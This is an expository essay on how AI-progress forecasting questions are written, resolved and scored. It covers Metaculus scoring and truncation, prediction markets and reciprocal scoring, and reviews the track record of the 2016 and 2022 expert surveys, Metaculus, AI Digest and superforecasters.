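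Annulling the question was fair to people who had forecast a rating that no longer existed. But it left open whether AI became as persuasive as OpenAI's old "high" level, which was the point of asking. A fallback rule could have had independent experts apply OpenAI's 2023 definition, or counted the removal as "No" because the rating never rose. Under the second rule, the 40% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.16. Either rule would have been defensible if AI Digest had chosen it in advance. Annulling questions after the fact can also bias a forecaster's record, as with the abandoned tests discussed earlier.

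The measurement can also change. The survey's median forecast for OSWorld, a test of computer use, was 60%. Epoch AI first reported a final score of 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6, and would have switched a yes/no question about reaching 70% from No to Yes. The rules should therefore include a last date for corrections.

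### All the conditions, or any of them

If a question requires every condition to be met, the hardest one determines when the milestone is reached. Suppose a question has four conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met by the deadline. The chance of meeting all four is 41%, while the chance of meeting at least three is 82%. For weakly general AI, a capable system could fail to qualify for years until someone staged a Turing test or tested it on an old Atari game. Accepting three out of four would avoid the delay, but a system could then qualify without being able to hold a convincing conversation.

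Joining conditions with "or" makes a milestone easier to reach, and forecasters can overlook the easier condition. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high". A "high" rating required a model either to help an expert develop a novel threat or to give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that truly novel threats would be hard to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. The question still resolved Yes because models met the second condition.

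### Who decides

Traders who thought old problems could count in the Olympiad market had some reason to, because Christiano and Yudkowsky's original discussion mentioned four Olympiads and let the AI run until the end of 2025. But the dispute was easy to settle because Christiano was available to answer questions.

Traders can't rely on a market's criteria staying fixed. After the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders were asked whether the market should copy the criteria of *AGI When?*, which were marked as a draft that might change. Another market, on AI events in 2026, included xAI selling shares to the public as a possible event. After xAI merged with SpaceX, a trader asked whether a SpaceX share sale would count, and the creator said yes. The ruling was sensible, but anyone who had bet that xAI wasn't ready to go public by itself lost because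 of a decision about SpaceX.

Naming the judge in advance avoids some of these arguments. Manifold's question *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* was based on a prediction by the Forbes writer Rob Toews. Its creator promised to follow Toews's verdict even if others disagreed, so traders knew whose opinion they were forecasting. But a verdict from the person who made the prediction is poor evidence of whether it came true. A question that runs to 2100 and relies on a single judge, such as Bostrom, also needs a substitute judge.

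### Strict criteria or expert judgment

The main advantage of strict criteria is that everyone can read them before forecasting and check them afterwards. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI based on a list of tasks, such as translating any published mathematical proof into symbols that a computer can verify. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that other experts' support raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't respond. Forrester now complains that Marcus is using a list of ten requirements, and it thinks several of them describe superintelligence. Whether or not that's fair, readers can compare the two lists, which they couldn't do with an expert's private idea of AGI.

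The main objection to strict criteria is that an AI can meet them without having the ability people care about, or have the ability without meeting them. Every task in the weakly general AI question takes hours or days, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do an office job for a month. Another system could do most office jobs but fail the Turing test because it refuses to pretend to be human. Forecasters may also ignore the criteria and predict when their own idea of AGI will arrive, in which case nobody knows what the median forecast means.

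Expert judges can allow for such accidents, for example by deciding that a new test is a fair replacement for an old one, or that a company met a benchmark by training on the answers. However, forecasters then also have to predict what the judges will decide. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Huang, Marcus and Forrester reached three different verdicts on the same model, so a panel's answer could depend on which of them was on it.

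A panel also needs a well-designed question. LEAP asked its members which of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match the world at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objects that respondents had to choose one of the three, even if they expected something else. The wording also asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they thought rapid progress had no chance of being the majority's choice, so a scorer can't treat that 30% as a probability.

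For deadlines within a year or two, strict criteria are usually better, because the tests will probably still exist and still be hard enough to be useful. Over decades, few tests will last, so a written definition and a panel to apply it are safer. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules combine the two approaches well by fixing the test and the pass mark but leaving the details to a committee. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose a third. The rules can change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

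### Rewriting a vague forecast

In November 2026 Patel wrote that AIs as good as the best humans at AI research were "only a couple of years away". A question writer could turn this into the following:

*By 30 November 2028, will an AI system match leading human AI researchers in a blind comparison?*

- Patel appoints one member of a panel, a sceptic appoints another, and those two choose a third. Each member names a substitute.
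- The panel selects 30 unpublished research projects, each of which would take a strong researcher about a month. One AI system and one researcher from a leading laboratory work on each project separately, with the same computing budget. The researcher can use AI tools from November 2026 but nothing newer.
- Specialists who don't know which result is which choose the better one. The AI passes if it wins at least 12 of the 30 comparisons.
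- The system can use any software its developers provide, but gets no human help after it starts. An unreleased system is eligible if the panel supervises the test. A developer's statement is not enough.
- The milestone's date is the day the system finishes its last project. The panel has until 28 February 2029 to publish or correct the result.

The fallback rules cover what might go wrong:

- If no system has passed and the panel thinks the tests were too few to settle the matter, it votes by 28 February 2029 on whether any system that existed by the deadline would probably have passed. An abstention counts as No.
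- If a government or the companies themselves halt AI research, the question stays open until the deadline and can still resolve No.
- If a developer merges, closes or changes its name, its systems remain eligible.
- The panel can clarify the rules but can't change the pass mark. It dates every clarification and keeps the original text public.

The pass mark is 12 wins instead of 15 to avoid the problem with the Loebner Prize. An AI exactly as good as the researchers would win at least 15 comparisons only 57% of the time, but at least 12 about 90% of the time. An AI that wins a quarter of comparisons on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

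Patel would need to agree that this is what he meant, and give a probability. He might object that month-long projects don't test whether an AI can choose a research direction that proves valuable years later. If so, he and the question writer should change the projects before anyone makes a forecast. The test would also take 30 months of leading researchers' time, and perhaps nobody will pay for that. There is therefore a good chance that the panel's vote will decide the question, so forecasters should know who is on the panel before they give a probability.

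## How forecasting platforms score questions about dates

Even a well-written question needs people who will forecast honestly and keep their forecasts up to date. Platforms encourage this with points, prizes or trading profits, but these work less well on AI questions that may stay open for decades.

### The log score on Metaculus

On a Metaculus date question, each person enters a probability curve over a range of dates. When the event happens, Metaculus scores the curve by taking the logarithm of its density on that date, so higher is better. It measures density relative to the range, so an even spread has a density of 1 whether the range covers two years or two hundred. It also adds 0.01 to every density to keep anyone from getting an infinitely bad score for ruling out the actual date.

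If the event falls outside the question's date range, Metaculus scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end of the range, as on a yes/no question. Someone who put 10% after the last date gets the same score whether AI reaches the milestone the following year, a century later or never. The censored log score treats an event that has not happened yet in the same way.

Metaculus turns these log scores into two kinds of points. The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one. For date questions, the formula that Metaculus gives is

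baseline score = 100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2

Here f is the forecaster's density on the date of the event and b is the flat forecast's density. If one end of the range is open, b is 0.95, because the flat forecast puts 5% of its probability beyond that end. On a yes/no question, the baseline score is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast gets 0, and a 100% forecast of the correct answer gets 100.

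The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

Take the three people from earlier who forecast a milestone that AI reached in 2029. Suppose they are the only forecasters on a question whose range runs from 2026 to 2045 and is open at the late end:

| Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score |
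|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% by 2040 | +52 | +255 |
| 1% in 2029, 99% in 2030 | −75 | −127 |
| 1% in 2029, 99% in 2040 | −75 | −127 |

The log score gives no extra credit for a near miss. Metaculus users were split on whether closeness should count, and the platform kept the log score because it was simpler and already in use. Metaculus also prefers it to the Brier score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and one of the platform's main goals is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. That is a good reason to use the log score for AI questions too, and to prefer it to the CRPS, which is built from Brier scores.

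Awarding prizes based on a proper score can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Metaculus divides tournament money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Squaring encourages people to answer every question, but it also rewards gambling. A certain 10 points gives 100 when squared, while an even chance of 0 or 20 points averages 200. Metaculus considers the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. A tournament about AI may have too few, because AI forecasts tend to come true together.

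Paying only the top few forecasters is riskier. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the correct distributions competed against 30 others. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% when distorting two of the five forecasts. Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

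### Score truncation

Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole time a question is open. Each forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the time before a person's first forecast counts as zero. This encourages people to update their forecasts, which matters to readers who want the current probability.

Averaging scores over time creates a problem when a question can resolve early in only one direction. Metaculus's example is "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes on any day but No only in 2030. Suppose the question is open for 48 months and the only mission flies at the end of the first month, with a 20% chance of success. If it fails, every forecaster drops to 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows, and scores almost +100 for each of the remaining 47 months.

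If the average stopped at resolution, the first month's forecast would make up the whole score after a landing but only 1/48 of it after a failure. The forecaster would therefore give Yes a weight of 0.2 and No a weight of 0.8/48, or 0.017. The best forecast for that month would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.017), or 92%, instead of the 20% the forecaster believes.

Metaculus prevents this with what it calls score truncation. After an early resolution, it counts the rest of the scheduled time as zeros and includes them in the average. The first month then counts for 1/48 whatever happens:

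| Method and first-month forecast | Score if someone lands | Score if nobody does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation, 20% | −132 | +99 | +53 |
| No truncation, 92% | +88 | +92 | +91 |
| Truncation, 20% | −3 | +99 | +79 |
| Truncation, 92% | +2 | +92 | +74 |

The incentive is weaker if the event could happen at any time. With a 20% chance spread evenly over the four years, the best dishonest forecast would be about 65% after one day, compared with an honest 20%, and about 26% after a year, compared with an honest 16%.

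In 2021 the scoring rule at Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, lacked this correction. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the rule was improper using a question that has a 10% chance of resolving Yes within two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. Under the rule, the best opening forecast for that question is 74%. For a two-year question with a 1% chance of resolving Yes, all of it on the first day, they gave the best forecast as 99.86%. Their own method actually gives 88%, which is still far above 1%.

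Sempere and Lawsen found a real question that fitted the pattern, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's early probabilities looked too high. One question is weak evidence, since the crowd may have just overestimated the chance. Sempere and Lawsen also didn't think people were exploiting the rule deliberately.

AI date questions need truncation even more, because the possible dates are so far apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive after 10 years or after 100. Without truncation, each early forecast would count ten times as much if AGI arrived after 10 years than if it arrived after 100. The forecaster would maximize their expected score by putting 91% on the earlier date instead of 50%, and the published curve would make AGI look much closer than forecasters believed.

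### A question open until 2200

Truncation also makes the score for an early arrival very small. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI is due to stay open for 180 years. If it resolves at the start of 2028, forecasts will be scored for about 4% of that time, and the rest will count as zero. Metaculus's best possible baseline score on a date question is +183, so a perfect forecast held from the first day would get about +8, and the worst possible forecast would get about −10.

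Forecasters have even less reason to keep a forecast current. If an hour's research improved someone's curve by 50 points, which is a large gain, their final score would rise by 0.28 points for each year the better forecast was in place. This may help explain why old curves seem to remain in the Metaculus median.

The rule is still proper only for people who care as much about points in 2200 as in 2028. Someone who expects to stop caring in 2040 does best to move all their probability to dates before then, because points for later dates would arrive after they had stopped caring. Sempere and Lawsen found a forecaster reasoning this way about a four-year question on antitrust lawsuits. He wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points soon, while a No was probably five years off, when he wouldn't care about his predictions on the site.

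Metaculus's rankings can't quickly make up for this. According to its announcement of the current system, Metaculus ranks people on long questions only in leaderboards that cover long periods, such as 2021 to 2025. So people who forecast on the weakly general AI question are presumably motivated mainly by curiosity or by knowing that others quote the median.

A spot score avoids the dilution because it grades only the forecast standing at one chosen moment and gives it full weight. For the question on weakly general AI, that moment was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the spot score will test foresight over eight years. But it will cover only people who forecast in those two days, almost three years before ChatGPT, and no later forecasts will count towards it.

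Metaculus has suggested ranking people on the forecasts they hold 10% of the way through a question's life. On this question that would be January 2038, which is probably too late to be useful. A spot score every January would work better. Metaculus would have to fix the weights in advance and add the scores up, because dividing the total by the number of Januaries before the milestone arrived would bring back the bias that truncation removes.

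A question with an earlier end date would also help. If this one had closed at the start of 2040, with everything later counted as a single outcome, an arrival at the start of 2028 would count for about 40% of the score. But nobody would then learn how forecasters divide their probability between 2045 and 2145.

### Markets with a series of deadlines

Prediction markets mostly trade yes/no contracts, so they cover dates with a series of deadlines. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens by its deadline, and its price is roughly the traders' probability. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows one such series from Kalshi, a US exchange. In early April 2026 the prices implied this curve:

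| Deadline | Price of Yes | Implied chance for the period since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 11% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 18% |
| Later or never | – | 56% |

The contracts pay out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, so they are bets on a company's statement rather than on what AI can do. Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived wouldn't count, because he runs Nvidia, not OpenAI.

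Polymarket, a rival that uses cryptocurrency, has a similar contract for the end of 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gave the contract's price as 12% in early June. That is consistent with Kalshi's 15% in early April, because if an announcement was equally likely on any day, the price should have fallen from 15% to 12% by June without any news.

Prices in a series can also be inconsistent. Suppose "before 2028" trades at 30 cents and "before 2030" at 25 cents. These can't both be honest probabilities, because any announcement before 2028 is also before 2030. A trader can buy No on the earlier deadline for 70 cents and Yes on the later one for 25, spending 95 cents for a certain payout of at least $1. The Yes contract pays $1 if the announcement comes before 2028, the No contract pays $1 if it comes after 2029 or never, and both pay if it comes in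 2028 or 2029.

The contradiction can persist because traders who could profit by correcting it may have to wait until the end of 2027 for their money. If a trader instead invested the 95 cents elsewhere at 4% a year in April 2026, it would grow to almost $1.02 by then, so the trade isn't worth making.

Comparisons between platforms are harder still. In April 2026, Manifold's play-money copy of Metaculus's stricter AGI question had an expected date of 2036, several years later than the Metaculus median. However, Manifold shows a mean, which is often later than the median, and the market had only 23 traders. Small differences in the rules can matter too. Kalshi relies on OpenAI for the outcome, while Polymarket also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket gave Polymarket's wording a C because it lists several sources but provides no way to settle a disagreement between them.

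Real-money AGI markets also have little money in them. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* recorded 504 traders in June 2026, a total volume of $78,000 and about $9,000 available to trade against. One person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price substantially. The 2025 version had a volume of $358,000, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Traders seem to prefer questions that pay out soon. Bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* in The Information.

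At the April prices, a sceptic could buy No on "before 2030" for 56 cents and collect $1 at the end of 2029 if there had been no announcement. At 4% interest, 56 cents would grow to 65 cents by then, so the bet is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance of an announcement below 35%. Buying Yes for 44 cents is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance above 48%, assuming they expect any announcement in mid-2028. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures would expect to earn more by leaving the money in a bank. A price of 44% is therefore compatible with a typical trader's estimate anywhere from 35% to 48%.

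The band widens as the deadline gets further away. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth between five and six cents today, so the price of a contract that long would give almost no information about what traders believe. A platform could remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Traders can also sell early if the price moves in their favor, but then they are partly forecasting what other traders will pay.

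### Scoring people against other forecasters

Some proposals reward people for predicting other forecasters' answers, so scoring doesn't have to wait for the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person more the closer they come to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

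Participants could also all give the same lazy answer, such as the first figure in a web search, and still win. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't last if everyone knows that at least one participant always makes the effort, because the others then have to match that person's answer.

In a June 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people were given ten questions about matters such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group was told that prizes would depend on accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) that they would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, in which lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-prize group. The first two were statistically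 indistinguishable.

On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of answers, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). The measure was a poor one because it added up the squared distances from the outcome to each of five percentiles, so the best strategy was to give the same number five times. With a fairer test, such as quantile loss, a worse score would be worrying for forecasts of dates, which depend on the whole curve. A larger limitation is that every question resolved within four weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts of AI in 2040.

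The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that forecasters may share a bias, which the method then rewards them for repeating. Superforecasters put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3%. A person scored against them who believed 16% and foresaw their answer would have done best to say 2.3%. If that person cared equally about the truth and the prize, they would have said about 9%. Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so people don't gain by assuming the superforecasters are biased. But that record doesn't rule out a shared mistake about AI.

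Private information raises a similar difficulty, since forecasters have no reason to use a fact the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This works for an obscure article, but not for an unreleased model that only a company's employees have seen.

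A self-resolving market applies the same idea to trading and pays out according to its own final price or forecast. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, studied one experimentally as an option for questions that won't be answered for a long time. In the simplest version, a trader can push the price in any direction and profit, because no outside event will prove the price wrong. Manifold's topic page *Self-resolving* describes such markets as generally a bad idea, "as many experiments have demonstrated", but with some appeal where finding the true answer would cost millions.

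A more careful design ends the market at random after one of the forecasts and scores nearly everyone against that last forecast. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know the most. Suppose I believe 30%, and I think there is a one-in-four chance that later evidence will lead the last forecaster to 60% and a three-in-four chance that it will lead them to 20%. The average is 30%, so I should report 30%. Honesty is provably an equilibrium here, meaning that nobody gains by lying if they expect everyone else to be honest. But if people expect the last forecaster to follow fashion, they score better by following it too. For AGI, a last forecaster who arrives a month after the first may know hardly any more.

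### Short-term questions as stand-ins

Short-term questions avoid this circularity because real events settle them. An organiser who wants to know who is right about 2040 can ask about next year's test scores or revenue, then give more weight to the people who did well. This produces results quickly and gives people a reason to update their forecasts.

The objection is that someone has to know which short-term results matter. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". Two people might agree that AI will be able to do week-long programming projects next year but disagree by 20 years about when it will replace most workers, so the programming result wouldn't show whose long-run forecast is better. If they instead gave the programming question 70% and 40%, success would favour the person who said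 70% by 1.75 to 1, but only on their programming forecasts.

It is also unclear how well skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The forum post *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions where the forecast from five years before the answer could be graded.

The safest stand-in for a distant deadline is probably an earlier deadline for the same event, because it doesn't require a theory about which events lead to others. Metaculus (2023) used this approach to ask when AI will resolve yes/no questions on the site. By September 2025, the 2025 deadline had resolved No, and the 60 forecasters gave a 70% chance that it would happen by 2030 and 85% by 2035. Each deadline produces its own score, so forecasters can be scored before the question closes at the end of 2049.

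## What the scored record of AI forecasts shows

Several groups have scored large sets of AI forecasts, and their results seem to conflict. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast the next six years fairly well, while most people who made forecasts in 2022 or 2025 expected slower progress than occurred. Some of the difference comes from who made the forecasts, what they forecast and when, and some from how each group calculated its scores.

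### The 2016 survey after six years

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers about human-level AI and 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. For each task, researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of it being feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for building the system, so he scored the probabilities of each task being feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

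He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The score worsened to 0.26 (0.27 in the body of his article) when he made every date 1.5 times later, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times sooner.

These scores depend on how Levermore handled times between the researchers' three dates. He rounded down to the probability they gave for the latest date that had passed, instead of drawing a curve between the dates. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within three years and 50% within ten. At five and a half years, a straight line gives 24%, but he counted 10%. AI had succeeded by then, so rounding down worsened the score for that task from 0.57 to 0.81. For beating people at the video game Angry Birds, a straight line gives 80%, but he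 counted 50%. AI hadn't done it, so rounding down improved the score from 0.64 to 0.25.

Levermore thought that rounding penalised the researchers unfairly. It does make them look too slow, because the rounded probabilities add up to only 6.8 tasks, while straight lines give 9.2. But the gains and losses in the Brier score nearly cancel out. Rounding has a larger effect on the comparison with other dates, because a small change of date can drop a forecast from 50% to 10%. Scoring his published medians with straight lines gives much smaller differences:

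| Dates used | Levermore's Brier score | With straight lines between dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The researchers' own dates still do best, but only 0.015 better than the later ones. A single verdict can change the score by more than that. Levermore's first version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), gave a score of 0.19. He then changed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in a game. The researchers had given the StarCraft milestone a 50% chance, which scores the same under either verdict, so the second change alone raised the score to 0.21.

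Someone who knew only that about a third of the tasks would be done could have given each one a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first. AI had done four of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. According to Levermore, AI had progressed faster than they expected at text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

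He also counted only what companies had publicly done, though the survey asked what they could do. For example, perhaps no leading laboratory had seriously tried Angry Birds. His count of 10 is therefore probably low, and he gave a range of 7 to 15.

The survey's ten-year mark passed in 2026, but scoring the forecasts at that date can't improve the Brier score much, because the median date for 15 of the 32 tasks was exactly ten years. The researchers gave those tasks a 50% chance by then, which scores 0.25 whatever happened. Proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals is a more informative task. The researchers gave it a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within fifty. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open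 problems by October (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If that counts, the 10% forecast scores 0.81. A strict judge could object that the task also required AI to come up with the theorems itself.

### The same questions six years later

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander independently graded the 2016 survey. He counted six milestones that came before their median date and six that came after it or were overdue. This even split looked remarkably accurate, but the count was biased because all six early milestones had median dates of 2026, and in 2023 a milestone with that date could be counted as early but not yet as late. Lehmann found the same bias on Metaculus. Levermore avoided it by grading every task at the same point.

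AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022 with about 740 researchers, nearly all of them new. Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. This count was bound to be even more lopsided, because the earliest median date was 2024 and so nothing could have been late. The probabilities are stronger evidence, since the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Even if each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance, only about three would be expected by then.

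Some of the nine milestones had been met before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed they were misreading the question because it described something already done. But they did no better on the five milestones that, by the judges' count, ChatGPT met three months after the survey. They had forecast that these would take four to ten years.

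Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of progress and picked a number of years that sounded right for an easy or a hard problem. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard problem will be right if asked six years before the breakthrough, but far off if asked three months before it. The two surveys fit this fairly well. In the six years between them, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six years expected if respondents always gave the same number. Luck may therefore explain much of the 2016 result.

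### Metaculus up to 2023

In 2023 Metaculus scored all of its resolved AI questions after someone claimed that its forecasts were "near chance". On 64 yes/no questions, the community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. The site's own aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. On 88 questions about numbers and dates, Metaculus used a CRPS averaged over each question's range, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

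| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 questions about numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's aggregate | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50%, or an even spread | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A score of 0.207 is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Metaculus simulated a crowd whose probabilities were all exactly right, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time because many of the probabilities were close to 50%.

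Neither baseline is hard to beat, however. When few questions resolve Yes, anyone who always gives a low probability will score better than a forecast of 50%. An even spread does badly whenever the question writer chose a range much wider than anyone thought plausible. Metaculus also averaged each score over the whole time a question was open, so the scores include forecasts made when the answer was nearly known. Comparing AI questions with questions on other subjects is more useful. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo in which Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule on its AI questions, but by less than on its questions in general.

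Metaculus's aggregate forecast did better than the community's on yes/no questions and slightly worse on the others. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on some numerical questions, and that the aggregate increased the error by making the community's forecasts more extreme.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts taken together were neither too fast nor too slow. When forecasters were too optimistic, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between that and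 their median.

About 70% of the forecasts scored better than an even spread of probability would have. Their average log score was 0.70, where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Prieto thinks the AI questions may have been harder, or that forecasters may have put less effort into them. He also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress at all. The computing questions, for example, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the machines near the top had none of the graphics chips used for AI.

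### One year ahead, among people who expected fast progress

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked 421 people for forecasts about AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI helped to analyse the answers. AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. They were probably among the most bullish forecasters.

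| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
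| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

They did well on most of the benchmarks, but some of their accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the combined median of 40% was nearly perfect because these errors offset each other. On SWE-bench, OpenAI's later audit suggests that a model that solved only the sound tasks could not have scored 88%, although Epoch AI had doubted that faulty tasks held scores down.

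They underestimated revenue by almost half. The outdated starting figure explains only part of the error, because even from the correct figure, the growth they expected would have brought revenue to only about $22 billion.

The median forecasts that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting.

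Between a third and two fifths of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration. On revenue, only 58% did.

### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The four main results on AI surprised both groups, but especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened:

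| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts both greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did worse than a formula that extended the current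 trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula.

The institute's current panel, LEAP, began forecasting in 2025, and Todd is a member. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. The score reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had $100 billion by July.

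Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had predicted slightly too fast a pace. He suggests that someone who had stretched the leaders' six-month forecasts to between six and 18 months would have done pretty well. "Slightly" understates the error at the upper end of that range, where a forecast takes three times as long as promised to come true.

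Todd's review should be discounted a little because he chose the forecasts himself and many had deadlines at the end of 2026. In October, forecasts that AI had already exceeded counted as too slow, while forecasts it might still fall short of could not yet be scored. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be an example of the second kind. But a forecaster who said 32% when the result was 94% was far off, whatever the cutoff. Todd also credits most forecasters with one success, expecting little effect on employment and economic growth so soon.

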